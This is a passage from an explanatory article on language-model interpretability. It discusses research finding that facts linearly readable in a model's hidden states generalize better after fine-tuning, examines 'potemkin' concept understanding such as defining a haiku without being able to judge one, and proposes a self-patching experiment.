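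Some facts a model already knows are also more useful than others for learning something new. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) fine-tuned models on arbitrary labels that followed a hidden rule. For example, a model might learn that in a certain novel the emblem of Paris is a crab and the emblem of Tokyo is a zebra. The model is never told the rule, which is that every European place has the crab and every Asian place has the zebra. They test whether it has learned the rule by checking whether it gives Munich the crab.

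This is closer to applying a concept than chaining is, because the model has to sort new cases by a category it already knows. Mehri and Schütze tested 70 such rules on eleven models with up to 27 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, they measured how well each model could recall the underlying facts, such as which continent Munich is in, and how well a simple linear formula could predict those facts from the model's hidden states.

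Within each model, the linear readability of a fact had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with success on new cases. Recall had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74, which fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for linear readability. So a model's ability to state a fact predicted less well whether it could build on that fact than its internal representation of the fact did. The study didn't vary readability, so it can't show that readability causes the success. But the results suggest that fine-tuning on the same number of examples could transfer well for one concept and badly for another.

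### From facts to concepts

Misrouting is a plausible explanation for some potemkins. A model might store the 5-7-5 pattern where it can be recalled to define a haiku but not used to judge a poem. That would be what Queloz and Beckmann describe as a mechanism that is present but inactive, and further training might fix it.

But none of these experiments shows that this happens. The second step in a chaining question is to look up another fact, whereas judging a haiku requires counting syllables, which a model may do badly even with the definition in the right layer. One of the trained models in *CORE* got an exercise on orthogonal matrices wrong with the definition in its prompt, so it can't have failed because it didn't retrieve the definition. Writing out the steps greatly improved chaining for Qwen2.5-7B, but DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning gave it no consistent advantage on the potemkin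 benchmark.

Self-patching could test the idea more directly. Researchers could save a model's state at the word "haiku" while it gives a correct definition, then copy that state into a question where it misjudges a poem. They would have to choose the layers using other poems, because with only two possible answers, a search through 1,296 layer pairs would almost always find one that changes "no" to "yes". They would also need to try the state for another concept, such as "sonnet", to check that the correction depends on the definition of a haiku. Nobody appears to have run this experiment.
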